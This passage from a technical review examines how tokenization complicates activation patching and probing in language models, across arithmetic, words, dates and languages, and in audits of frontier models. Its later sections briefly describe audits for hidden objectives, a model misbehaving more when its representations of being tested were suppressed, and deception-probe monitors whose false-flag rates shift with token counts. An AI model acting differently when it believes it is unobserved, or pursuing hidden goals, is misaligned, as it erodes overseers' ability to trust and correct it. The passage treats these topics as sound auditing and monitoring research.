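Haklay and colleagues measured how often a circuit's most likely next token matched that of the full model. On the task of completing a later year, position-aware circuits in GPT-2 small matched the full model about as often as ordinary circuits did, but with orders of magnitude fewer connections. They were also much smaller on the other tasks, including two in Llama 3 8B. Part of this reduction follows almost automatically, because an ordinary circuit has to include each chosen connection at every position, even where it does nothing. However, treating positions separately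 gives the method more connections to search. For the task with Mary and John, there are about 590,000 in GPT-2 small and 26 million in Llama 3 8B, so the method estimates their effects from gradients instead of patching each one.

The choice of spans affects the result. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some of the schemas. For the task with years, one of Claude's schemas put all four digits of the first year in a single span, while the human schema separated the first two from the last two. Small circuits found with Claude's schema matched the model less well than those found with the human schema. When the researchers told Claude which tokens most influenced GPT-2's output, it separated the digits as the human schema did. There is no general rule for choosing a good schema. The method also requires all prompts to have their spans in the same order.

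If a model tokenizes each digit separately, a schema could give the hundreds, tens and ones of each number their own spans and leave the hundreds span empty for 98. A researcher could then combine results from 347 + 231 and 98 + 231. But the schema matches different examples with each other, and each example still needs a counterfactual whose tokens line up with its own. The researcher would therefore have to patch only between numbers of the same length, then combine the two sets of scores.

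Schemas don't fix tokenization problems in the output either. Llama 3 8B scored 0 percent on the task with years because its tokenizer splits years differently from GPT-2's, so Haklay and colleagues ran that task only on GPT-2.

### Replacing the whole question

A coarser approach is to replace the activations of an entire question, so individual tokens don't need counterparts with the same role. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, tested this on school mathematics problems in Llama 3.3 70B. At one layer, they replaced the activations at every token of a question with those from another question of the same length, then let the model write its reasoning and an answer. They measured how far this moved the probability of the correct answer towards its value for the other question. A score of 1 means it reached that value.

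In one experiment, Qu and Gomes used two questions, and the one being patched needed one more operation. They padded the simpler question with a clause that required no calculation so that the lengths matched, which lowered accuracy from 95.0 to 93.4 percent. The effect of the patch was 1.00 before layer 22 and had fallen to 0.21 by layer 36. In another experiment, the two questions differed only in their numbers, and the effect fell from 0.62 at layer 39 to 0.26 at layer 40. A patch has little effect once earlier layers have extracted the needed information from the question, so Qu and Gomes conclude that Llama determines which operations to use by layer 36 and takes in the numbers around layer 40.

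They found similar patterns in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, which split numbers into single digits, so this type of patching works with either type of tokenizer. For the experiment on numbers, they patched only the number tokens in these two models and kept every number at the same position in both questions. The measurement is also harder to interpret in these models because it uses the next-token probability just before the answer. In Llama, that token contains the whole answer if it is below 1,000, but in Gemma and Qwen it would contain only the first digit.

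The main limitation of overwriting a whole question is that it can't show which number or digit the model used at a given step, though it can show at which layers the question's numbers matter. The model writes its reasoning after the patch, so the result also includes any effect that changes in this text have on the answer.

### Patching written-out reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, it may need dozens of passes before it reaches the answer. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, tried to find which parts of that reasoning carry information that affects the answer. They ran Qwen2.5 0.5B on 32 word problems, once with a prompt that led it to reason first and once with a prompt that led it to answer directly. Both prompts led it to write "The answer is" before the answer, so the researchers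 could match that position between the two runs.

For each attention head and each token of the written reasoning, they copied the head's output at that token into the direct run, at the position just after that phrase. Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect, so they grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, selected the three best heads for each group, and patched all the selected heads together.

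This moved the direct run's next-token distribution closer to that of the run with reasoning, reducing the distance between them from 0.387 to 0.242 on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. When the researchers selected heads by how much they favoured the correct answer, patching recovered an average of 17.8 percent of the difference between the two runs. Random activations did not reproduce these improvements, but activations from the reasoning about a different problem reduced the distance to 0.259, almost 90 percent of the full reduction. Most of what the patch transferred therefore can't have been the problem's intermediate results. It may have been something more general, such as the way answers look after a written solution.

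Disabling the selected heads while Qwen reasoned reduced its accuracy from 65.6 percent to zero, while disabling randomly chosen heads reduced it to 37.5 percent. The selected heads clearly matter, but Qwen needs many abilities to finish a written solution, and its errors included omitting the final phrase and copying from the worked example in the prompt.

The experiment is small, and Dura and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer. In Qwen that is one digit, so two solutions ending in 326 and 391 would count as having the same answer token. Patching took about 30 seconds per reasoning token on one graphics processor, or about 25 minutes for a 50-token solution, in a model with only half a billion parameters. The method copies activations from the reasoning into a run that contains no reasoning text, so it can't show how a change early in the reasoning would alter the sentences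 after it.

### When the first digit changes the second

The same problem arises even in a three-digit answer. Suppose a model with single-digit tokens answers 347 + 231 = with 5, 7 and 8. A researcher copies some activations from 447 + 251 = 698 into this run, and the model now outputs 6, 9 and 8. The second digit could have changed in two ways. The model may have used the patched activations again to compute that digit, which would be a direct effect. Or the patch may have changed only the first digit directly, and the model may have produced a 9 because the first digit was now 6. The wrong answer 391 to 246 + 155 suggests that this second route is realistic.

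To separate the two, the researcher can supply the first digit instead of letting the model write it. This gives four runs. In the table, which uses invented numbers, each entry is the logit of 9 minus the logit of 7 for the second digit:

| | First digit 5 | First digit 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | −8 | −5 |
| Patch | −2 | 4 |

The total effect is a 12-point rise in the score, from −8 to 4. With the original 5 in place, the patch raises the score by 6, which is its direct effect. Without the patch, changing the 5 to a 6 raises the score by 3. These two increases total only 9 points because each change has a larger effect when the other is present. A researcher who always supplied the original 5 would find that the model still prefers 7, although the patched model writes 9 when it generates the whole answer itself.

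Studies of longer texts have found both routes. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steered OLMo 2 32B as it wrote descriptions and then made a choice. The steering added a vector related to valence (how positive or negative something is) to the model's activations. The words written under steering were enough to affect the later choice. But steering also affected the choice when the researchers applied it only while the model read back descriptions it had written without steering. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly separated the two routes for hints about a question's answer. Written reasoning carried part of a hint's effect even when it never mentioned the hint.

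Supplying the original digits removes the route through the text, but it puts the model in a state it would rarely reach by itself, where its activations favour 6 while the text already contains a 5. The model's response to this conflict might reveal little about ordinary addition. Letting the model write its own digits avoids the conflict but mixes the two effects again. Joint-token patching doesn't solve this either, because it weights each first digit by the original model's probability. If that model almost never writes 6, what the patched model does after a 6 barely affects the result.

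Sometimes the researcher wants to study a conflict in the text. Qu and Gomes gave Llama the same written solution after both questions in a pair. The solution answered the simpler question but left out a step that the harder one needed. In the run on the harder question, they patched only the solution's last token and measured how likely the model was to move on to its final answer. The effect rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36. The solution's text was the same in both runs, so it can't explain the difference.

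### What better tools can't remove

The undefined score for 578 and 588 was a tooling problem. Whole-answer scores and next-token patching both fix it easily, so a benchmark could include arithmetic in Gemma and Qwen if the models solve enough of the problems. The number of positions and connections to test is also mostly a tooling problem, since gradients can estimate many effects at once. The missing hundreds digit in 98 comes from the input, so no method can change it, but researchers can work around it by patching between numbers of the same length and then combining the results across lengths.

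The route through the text exists whenever a model writes an answer in several passes, even if its tokens hold several digits. Llama 3 writes 223016 as 223 and then 016, so a patch that changes the first chunk can affect the second in both ways. Each further token adds more combinations to test. For example, testing the third digit of 578 with and without a patch, and with the original or changed version of each earlier digit, takes eight runs.

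Researchers can still study one step at a time. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the circuit behind one component of a written deduction, such as the choice of a premise, using altered prompts with the same format and length. For 578, this would mean finding what produces the 5, what produces the 7 after a 5, and what produces the 8 after 57. A full explanation would also have to identify what each step takes from the digits already written and what it recomputes from the question. Some attribution methods, which estimate how much each token contributed to an output, now follow influence through generated text. FlashTrace, for example, scores a whole stretch of output and traces its influences back through the intermediate tokens, according to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026). Such estimates could show which digits to test, but researchers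 would still need interventions to confirm them.

Writing one digit at a time also gives researchers an intermediate result, such as the 5 in 578, that they can read without a probe and replace without editing activations. In a model that writes 578 as one token, the hundreds digit exists only inside the network until the whole answer appears.

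## Does the same difficulty arise with words, letters and dates?

In ordinary text, a token can be smaller or larger than the unit the model needs to work with. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into n·ort·he·astern, so the model has to assemble the word from four pieces that have little to do with its meaning. A common word such as "aluminum" may be a single token, so the model doesn't receive its eight letters individually, even when it has to predict whether the word will fit at the end of a line. Researchers have made progress on both problems, mostly by different methods.

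### Assembling a word at its last token

A position can't draw on later ones, so a model can't recognise "northeastern" until its last token. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to read the current token and its neighbours from the activations at each position. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, for the current token as well as the earlier ones. It did not drop this way at "Star" or at most other tokens. Words of several tokens showed the same pattern, in both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure and suggest that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole.

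Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether a word's last token contains the whole word. They gave Llama 2 7B the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and replaced X with a vector from the last token of a word in another text. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete word up to 64 percent of the time. The model can therefore regenerate the pieces from that one vector, even though a linear probe has difficulty reading them.

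This test failed at every layer for 22.6 percent of the words. The model may not assemble those words, or it may be unable to use a vector from a middle layer as an input.

Kaplan and colleagues propose that attention gathers the pieces and MLP layers then supply the word. To test the second step, they split words such as "eating" into eat·ing and removed only the MLP contributions that resembled the whole word. The share of words they could read from the last token fell from 85 to 18 percent, while removing the same number of random contributions had little effect. When they did the same with split country names, the model's accuracy on capital cities fell from 88 to 41 percent, while random removals lowered it to 74 percent.

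Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two steps by activation patching. They took words that have their own token, split them artificially, and checked how closely the activation at the last piece came to match that of the unsplit word. They then paired a split that Llama 2 7B handles well with one it handles badly:

- In po·or and err·or, the last piece is the same, so only attention can bring in the difference. Copying one early layer's attention output from the good run into the bad one moved the result 53 percent of the way to the first word, averaged over thousands of such pairs.
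- In fo·lder and fo·od, the first piece is the same. Copying the attention output now achieved only 1 percent, while copying the MLP output of the same layer achieved 53 percent.

That layer is the second of 32. Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested. Most of the assembly took one to five layers in models that encode positions by rotation, as Llama does, and five to ten in older designs that learn a separate vector for each position.

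The two studies differ on what the MLP layers do. Kaplan and colleagues describe them as retrieving a word from an "inner lexicon". Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP output up and down, saw the result change smoothly, and concluded that the layer doesn't look words up one by one. But scaling a looked-up vector would also change the result smoothly, so this experiment doesn't settle the question.

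### What this means for probing and patching

For a word of several tokens, the best place to probe or patch is usually the last token, a few layers in. Patching the last position of "northeastern" at the input changes only the token "astern", while patching it after the model has combined the tokens can replace the whole word. By then, patching the earlier tokens has little effect on the word, because their information has already moved to the last position. A researcher can therefore compare words of different lengths at their last tokens, although the text after the longer word is still shifted to later positions.

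Language models seem to retain the parts of a number more than the parts of a word. In Mistral, which gives each digit its own token, Levy and Geva could read every digit of a number from the representation of its last token. This makes sense if models keep the information they will use later, because arithmetic depends on each digit, but the meaning of "northeastern" doesn't depend on the piece "ort".

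A model can also fail to assemble a word from its tokens. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into ad·vanced, Llama 2 continued with words such as "technology", as it does after the unsplit word. When they split it into advance·d, the model continued with "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet", so a researcher who patched that last position would be studying a word other than "advanced".

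A simple probe in the early layers can warn of such failures. On isolated words in Llama 2, it ranked a success above a failure 94 percent of the time, but the test used only the best and worst fifths of the splits. The test also covered only words that have a single token of their own, because other words have no correct version to compare against. This leaves out rare words and technical terms, where assembly probably matters most.

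### Putting a date back together

The date 10271606, meaning October 27, 1606, has three parts: 10·27·1606. Llama 3 splits it into 102·716·06, so its first token combines the month with half of the day. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, measure such mismatches with a fragmentation ratio,

*F* = 0.10 *S* + 0.10 *D* + 0.05 (*N* − *N*₀) + 0.30 θ.

*S* is 1 if the tokenizer splits a year, month or day, and *D* is 1 if it loses a separator such as a slash. *N* is the number of tokens in the tokenizer's split, and *N*₀ is the number in the ideal split. θ is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the token counts of the two splits, so it is 1 when they have no tokens in common. Llama 3's split has the ideal number of tokens but has no tokens in common with the ideal split, so *F* = 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40.

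The choice of weights is debatable. Splitting the date into single digits gets a worse score of 0.55 (the printed formula gives 0.65), even though no token then mixes the month with the day. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the ratio rigorously.

They compared the ratio with accuracy on questions about dated events, using six models and four periods from 1600 to beyond 2025. Accuracy tended to be lower for more fragmented dates (a correlation of −0.61), but tokenization can't be the whole reason. Qwen2.5 14B splits every year into single digits, yet its accuracy also peaked for 2010 to 2025, probably because its training data contained more about those years. Averaged over three kinds of date task, Qwen2.5 7B also scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B, 57.1 percent to 50.3 percent, although Qwen's average ratio is almost twice as high.

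To find out where in the network a model reassembles dates, they gave four Qwen2.5 models pairs of dates in different formats. At each layer, they trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to tell whether the two dates were the same. The table shows the first layer at which the probe reached 80 percent accuracy:

| Model size | Dates from 1600 to 2010 | Dates from 2010 to 2025 | Dates from 2025 to 2599 |
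|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12 | Never | 12 |
| 1.5B | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| 3B | 8 | 21 | 8 |
| 7B | 4 | 17 | 4 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that larger models reassemble dates sooner. This roughly fits the first and last columns but not the middle one, which covers the most familiar dates. They attribute the delay in the middle column to uneven splitting of the "20" in these years, but Qwen's tokenizer always splits it the same way, into 2 and 0.

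More likely, the probe detects whether two dates differ, which is easier when they are centuries apart. Two dates between 2010 and 2025 always share the first two digits of the year and often the third. The table may therefore show how hard the comparison is rather than when the model has assembled each date.

Bhatia and colleagues also tried to trace the order in which Llama 3 combines the pieces of a date. For 03122025, which splits into 031·220·25, the highest-scoring order was 25, 220, 031 and then the answer. They repeated this on 100 dates and found that the order usually wasn't year, month, day. But the score combines several hand-weighted terms, including a bonus for left-to-right order, and they did not validate it for dates. Their interventions replaced words in the prompt, not activations, so the evidence for how models assemble dates is much weaker than the evidence for words.

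### Letters inside a token

Models learn a good deal about how tokens are spelled, even though a token's index number contains no information about its spelling. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which probes could recover a token's letters from its embedding, especially in larger models. One proposed reason is that related words often have unrelated tokens, and knowing how the words are spelled helps the model connect them. For example, GPT-2 has a single token for "dictionary" but splits "dictionaries" into diction·aries.

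This knowledge of spelling is incomplete, or at least hard for the model to use. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to count how often a letter appears in a single-token word, it answered correctly 66.5 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 73.5 percent when they split the same prompt into single-character tokens. The model still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, so hidden spelling explains only part of the difficulty.

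Showing a model the individual letters doesn't always help. On CUTE, a benchmark of how well models understand the makeup of their tokens, splitting the prompts into characters lowered Llama's score from 68.0 to 52.7 percent. The unfamiliar form of the text may have hurt performance more than the visible letters helped.

### Counting characters to break a line

The most detailed account of a model using units that its tokens don't show is about line breaks. When a document has a maximum line width, a model continuing it has to predict when the next line starts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would make 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, which doesn't.

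They found three main steps:

1. The embedding of each token contains information about its length. Attention heads in the first two layers use this to estimate the number of characters since the last line break. They roughly multiply the number of tokens by an average length of four characters, then correct for longer or shorter tokens.
2. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left.
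3. Near the end of the network, the model combines the remaining room with the length of the word it is about to write. If the word is too long, a line break becomes more likely.

The model represents the count as a position on a curve in about six dimensions, somewhat like the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers. The curve keeps nearby counts distinguishable without very large activations.

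To test whether the model uses this curve, Gurnee and colleagues changed the count in the "aluminum" example by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for a different count. This changed the model's prediction of a line break. Removing the six dimensions harmed predictions most where the next token was a line break. Some of the counting heads respond to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to code, so the researchers predicted that inserting it into ordinary text would disrupt the model's line-break prediction. It did so by diverting these heads' attention, whereas most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

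The intervention avoided the two usual obstacles to patching, even though the input didn't show individual characters. It didn't need two prompts with matching tokens, because the averages came from many texts with the same character count, and the model's output, a line break, could be scored as one token.

Finding the mechanism was harder than testing it. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching alone and made little progress. They had not separated the character count from the line width, and they had not expected the model to represent the width only at line breaks. They identified the right quantities after breaking the activations into sparse features and tracing how these influenced one another. The study of how the same model adds 36 and 59 used a similar method.

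So a researcher can study a unit that the tokenizer hides, but the researchers had several advantages in this case. Claude does the task well, a program can count the characters in any text, and they had a dictionary of 10 million features for the model. They still could not fully explain how Claude handles a next word that takes several tokens.

### Splitting the same text differently

Besides regrouping the digits in sums, Zheng and colleagues gave models unusual splits of whole prompts on 20 benchmarks. These splits used tokens from the model's own vocabulary, but in combinations that its tokenizer would never produce. The table shows how much of their normal performance three instruction-tuned models kept, in percent:

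| Model | Random finer split | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

This tolerance depends on later training. Models that had only been pretrained answered such prompts with garbled text like "Yoou" and "haviin". They still recognised the words. Llama's pretrained version could repeat an oddly split word 90.8 percent of the time, almost as often as the instruction-tuned version. But neither version could reliably tell an unusual split from a spelling mistake. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model continues in the same misspelled style, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the question looks like.

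The method keeps the weights and the text fixed, so any change in behaviour must come from the split. It also works well with patching. Busigin and Pinter used artificial splits to get a correct version of each word for comparison. One could similarly give Llama 3 the number 347 as 3·4·7 and test whether the neurons that normally add it still do so.

But such a test can't show what Llama would have learned if its tokenizer had always split numbers into digits. Llama was trained with multi-digit tokens, so it may first have to recombine 3·4·7 into 347. A drop in accuracy could come from that extra step, and steady accuracy wouldn't prove that the model used the same circuit.

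The test also changes only what the model reads. Zheng and colleagues found that models still write with their usual tokens, so the test can't replace the experiment in which Baeumel and colleagues varied the question and the answer separately. It works in only one direction, too. Qwen has no token for 347, so nobody can give it the number as a single token.

### Languages that need more tokens

Tokenizers split some languages much more finely than English, so findings about English may not carry over. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the test with unusual splits in 27 languages. Compared with normal tokenization, random splits lowered performance by an average of 23.8 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4 percent in Qwen3 8B and 9.9 percent in Gemma 3 12B. Languages that normally take more tokens per word were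 more sensitive.

For Bengali, Tamil and seven other languages, Qwen's normal tokenization is already close to one token per character. This leaves almost no finer splits to try, so Ghosh and Jyothi excluded these languages from their main comparison. The test is therefore least useful for some of the languages that tokenization affects most.

These results concern behaviour, and there is little direct evidence about whether explanations of a model's mechanisms are also weaker in such languages. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested models on dates in five languages and compared each model's accuracy with how well a linear probe could read date values from its activations. The correlation was 0.77 in English and only 0.10 in Hausa, so the probe's success was a much poorer guide to model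 performance in Hausa.

The models with more fragmented dates did much worse at date arithmetic in Hausa, but heavier splitting may not be the cause. By the paper's own measure, every tokenizer it lists splits ordinary Hausa dates less than English ones. Hausa also has far less training data, with 0.3 gigabytes in one web collection compared with about 300 gigabytes of English. Several models answered fewer than one in ten Hausa questions correctly, which leaves little variation for any probe to explain.

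The methods can at least be used in other languages. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to study why Gemma 2 9B makes more mistakes on Hindi mathematics problems when the words are reordered. They found that the middle layers contributed most to restoring correct answers. But they varied the word order, not the tokenization, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of finer splitting.

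Kaplan and colleagues gave Llama 2 new single tokens for frequent Arabic words that normally take several, building each one from the vector the model had assembled at the word's last token. When one of these words came next, the expanded model predicted its new token or its usual first token 41.4 percent of the time, while the original model predicted the usual first token 41.3 percent of the time. In English, the same change lowered the figure from 32.2 to 28.4 percent. The Arabic result is encouraging, but they added only words that the model could already assemble, so it doesn't show how often assembly fails in Arabic.

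A direct test would repeat Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments, which used only English, in a language that takes many more tokens per word. But their method needs thousands of single-token words, and such a language has few of them.

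## What does tokenization mean for audits of frontier models?

Auditors try to find out whether a model has properties that should worry its developer or users, such as a hidden goal or a tendency to deceive people. In many audits, they examine only what the model writes. To test a mechanism by activation patching, an auditor also has to read and change the model's activations, know exactly how the tokenizer splits each prompt, and find pairs of prompts whose tokens line up.

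Outsiders can do all of this with an open model. With a closed model, they normally see only text, so they can't run a patching experiment even if they know the tokenizer. But knowing the tokenizer helps them judge whether a mechanism found in an open model is likely to exist in the closed one.

### Which developers publish their tokenizers

| Developer | Models | Exact tokens | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
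| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral | Open releases | Public | Public |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Public | Closed |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Available from Google's software | Closed |
| Anthropic | Claude | Only the number of tokens | Closed |

OpenAI publishes its tokenizers in an open-source program called tiktoken (OpenAI, *How to count tokens with Tiktoken*, 2022). The changelog in openSUSE's copy of version 0.12.0 lists support for GPT-5 (*File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken*). A newer version, 0.14.0, came out on August 17, 2026 (Jain, *tiktoken 0.14.0*, 2026). Auditors can't confirm from it which tokenizer OpenAI uses for models released after that date.

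Sources disagree about whether Gemini's tokenizer is publicly available. *The African Language Tax* (2026), which compares how many tokens different languages need, describes the Gemini and Claude tokenizers as unreleased and excludes both from its main study. But Google Cloud's *List and count tokens* shows how to get the text and index number of every token in a prompt to Gemini 3.5 Flash, either online or on one's own computer. Google's *Class LocalTokenizer* describes the offline version as experimental and does not guarantee that it will work for future Gemini models.

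Google's examples also show why an auditor should run the tokenizer instead of relying on documentation. Two of them split the same question into the same eleven pieces but give the pieces different index numbers, presumably because one example is out of date.

How Gemini splits numbers is less clear. The Docs.rs page for *gemini-tokenizer 0.2.0*, an unofficial program, states that all Gemini models use the tokenizer of Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. Gemma 2 gives each digit its own token, and Gemma 4 reportedly does too. If Gemma 3 does the same, Gemini would split numbers into single digits. However, Buckley listed Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 among the models that group digits in threes from the left. Anyone can check a current model by having Google's software split 1234567.

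### What outsiders can infer about Claude

Anthropic's *Token counting* describes a service that returns the number of tokens in a prompt but not the tokens themselves. *The African Language Tax* argues that this makes independent audits of the tokenizer impossible. Outsiders have still worked out some of the tokenizer's rules.

Buckley tested how Claude 3 divides numbers into tokens by asking it to copy "1000" while limiting how many tokens it could write. With a limit of one token, it returned nothing. With two it returned "1", and with three it returned "1000". A tokenizer that groups digits from the left would have produced "100" before "1000", so Buckley concluded that Claude 3 groups them from the right.

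This is direct evidence about token boundaries, but it comes from one short number and models from 2024. Buckley also found that Claude 3 Haiku got 99 percent of long additions right, compared with 28.3 percent for Claude 2.1. That fits the conclusion, although better training could also explain the improvement. Anthropic did not announce a change in how it tokenizes numbers.

Meister, who wrote *TokEval*, later approximated Claude's splitting rules from token counts alone, using two kinds of test:

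- Repeat a string several times. If the count grows more slowly than the number of repetitions, the copies must be merging with each other.
- Join two strings and compare the count with the sum of their separate counts. If the joined version needs fewer tokens, the tokenizer must be combining text across the join.

Meister accepted a rule only if both tests supported it and several Claude models gave the same result. The approximation handles spaces, punctuation and apostrophes differently from GPT-4o's rules. It keeps GPT-4o's rule of grouping digits from the left, but token counts would be the same if digits were grouped from the right, so the direction is unknown for current Claude models. Repeating Buckley's copying test on them might settle it.

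The tokenizer can matter even in an audit that never looks inside the model. *Watermark Claims Under Test* describes an attempt to detect Claude's watermark, a statistical pattern that lets software recognise the model's text. This kind of watermark changes the probability of the next word depending on the last few tokens. The test has the model write a number and then choose one of four words, and measures whether the choice depends on the number. This works only if the number fills all the token positions that the watermark uses.

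Desyatirikov first tried the watermark test on Qwen2.5, where twelve digits take up twelve tokens. On Claude, twelve digits apparently take up only four tokens, or six with the spaces on either side. A number long enough to test Qwen could therefore be too short to test Claude. Claude also seems to have a separate token for the space after a number. If its watermark depended only on the last token, the test would miss it, because that token would be the same space every time.

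### What published studies leave out

An auditor who wants to apply a published finding to another model needs to know how both models tokenize the relevant text. Few of the 120 papers in the survey by Baeumel and colleagues provide it for numbers. They selected papers whose titles contained "math", "numer", "number" or "arithmetic", removed those on other topics, and classified the rest by hand:

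| What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|
| States how its models tokenize numbers | 11 |
| Compares single-digit and multi-digit models without saying so | 83 |
| Uses only one type without explaining why | 20 |
| Uses models whose tokenization is unknown | 6 |

None of the 11 papers in the first row discusses how tokenization changes what the model has to produce in one step. The survey shows a gap in reporting, but it doesn't show how many conclusions are wrong. Baeumel and colleagues say that the effect may be very small in some comparisons and that they can't estimate it. Searching by title also misses papers that test arithmetic as one task among many.

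Tokenization can mislead an auditor who asks whether a model settled on its answer before it wrote out its reasoning. Just before the models write a three-digit sum, probes can read all three digits in Llama 3 8B, but they read the last one poorly in Gemma 2 9B. Gemma writes the answer as three tokens, so it may not have computed the last digit yet. An auditor who overlooks this might conclude that Gemma is less certain of its answer or relies more on its written steps.

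The opposite error is also possible. An auditor might look in Gemma for neurons like those that set the last digit of a sum in Llama, find none at the equals sign, and conclude that Gemma has no such mechanism. The relevant neurons might be active only two forward passes later, when Gemma writes that digit.

Baeumel and colleagues recommend that researchers report tokenization alongside a model's size and training data, and limit claims about mechanisms to the type of tokenization they studied. This would prevent both errors, but models with the same type of tokenization may still use different mechanisms. Qwen and Gemma both split numbers into single digits, yet researchers who studied how they compare years reported different internal patterns. A finding from one model is therefore at best a hypothesis about another, even if both split text the same way.

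### How developers use interpretability in audits

Behavioural audits mostly avoid these problems because they score what models do rather than their activations. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it published a score for misaligned behaviour from an automated audit and compared the new model with Opus 4.6 and others, even though Opus 4.7 had a new tokenizer.

Developers have also used interpretability, usually with methods that don't require matched prompts. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only exchange text with the model, failed. Later that year, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a search for internal representations of being tested. Suppressing some of these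 made the model misbehave more often in some tests.

A sparse autoencoder gives every feature a value at every token, so an auditor can search a long conversation for places where a feature related to deception is active, without finding a second conversation of the same length. The auditor can also suppress a representation without a second conversation, by subtracting the same vector at every position. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar approach when they changed Claude's count of characters with averages taken from many texts.

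Tokenization becomes a problem again when an auditor wants to test a narrower explanation. Suppose a model seems to rate a safety report more favorably when the prompt attributes it to Anthropic instead of OpenAI. Patching could show where the name affects the rating, but the two names may have different numbers of tokens, in which case their activations would not line up one to one. The auditor could look for company names of equal token length, or copy only the activation at the last token of each name. The effect is easy to measure if the model answers with a single word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". If the model writes a page of reasoning first, the patch can also affect the verdict by changing that reasoning.

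Applying the arithmetic results to such cases is an extrapolation. Most of those results come from short sums in open models with no more than about 10 billion parameters, where researchers know the right answer and can derive what each intervention should do. A goal has no fixed set of tokens, and it may influence a model's choices over thousands of words. How the tokenizer splits any one word might therefore matter less for detecting a goal than how it splits 347 matters for explaining a sum. But long reasoning always takes many passes, so a different tokenizer wouldn't remove the problem of effects that travel through the written text.

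### When a new version changes the tokenizer

Anthropic announced that the tokenizer of Opus 4.7 turns the same text into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. According to *Token counting*, Claude Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 use the same tokenizer as Opus 4.7. Willison (2026) wrote in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* that Opus 4.7 appeared to be the first Claude model with a changed tokenizer. But if Buckley was right about Claude 3, the tokenizer had already changed by then, because Singh and Strouse found that Claude 2.1 split numbers by learned merges.

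Other developers change their tokenizers too. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* reports a vocabulary of 151,643 entries for Qwen 3, compared with 248,077 for Qwen3.8. Both split numbers into single digits, so the change affected text other than numbers. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) examines whether token counts can show that two online services offer models from the same family. It warns that variants with the same family name may have different tokenizers, so an auditor can't infer the tokenizer from the name.

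The new Claude tokenizer may also split numbers the same way as the old one. Desyatirikov sent the same strings to the counting service for Claude Haiku 4.5, which predates Opus 4.7, and for Fable 5.1. The token counts for strings of digits were the same. The only difference in the published comparison was that a space at the end of the text added a token for Haiku but not for Fable. The two models may therefore receive numbers in the same form when they do arithmetic, although the new tokenizer splits ordinary text more finely.

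Probes and feature dictionaries trained on one model usually need retraining for a new one, because the new model's activations are arranged differently. If both models use the same tokenizer, a researcher can run them on the same text and compare their activations token by token, for example to find which features the new model gained. If the tokenizers differ, the fiftieth token of one run may fall in a different sentence from the fiftieth token of the other.

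One solution is to compare the models only where both tokenizers end a token, such as at the ends of words. This is reasonable for many words, since a model normally builds its representation of a word at the word's last token. But a word that is one token in the old model may be several in the new one, and the two models may finish building its representation in different layers. A difference between their activations could then come from how the word was split rather than from a change in what the model has learned.

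A monitor's error rate can also change with the number of tokens. Suppose a monitor flags a conversation if a deception probe exceeds a threshold at any token, and the probe does so by mistake at one token in 100,000. If the mistakes are independent, the monitor wrongly flags 9.5 percent of conversations with 10,000 tokens. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 13,500 tokens, the monitor wrongly flags 12.6 percent, even if the probe is equally accurate at each token. The developer therefore has to reset the threshold after changing the tokenizer. Averaging the probe's output over all tokens avoids this effect, but it can hide a short deceptive passage.

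Researchers who measure how well models predict text already correct for a similar problem. *TokEval* compares models by bits per byte, which is

−(1/*B*) Σ log₂ *p*(*t*),

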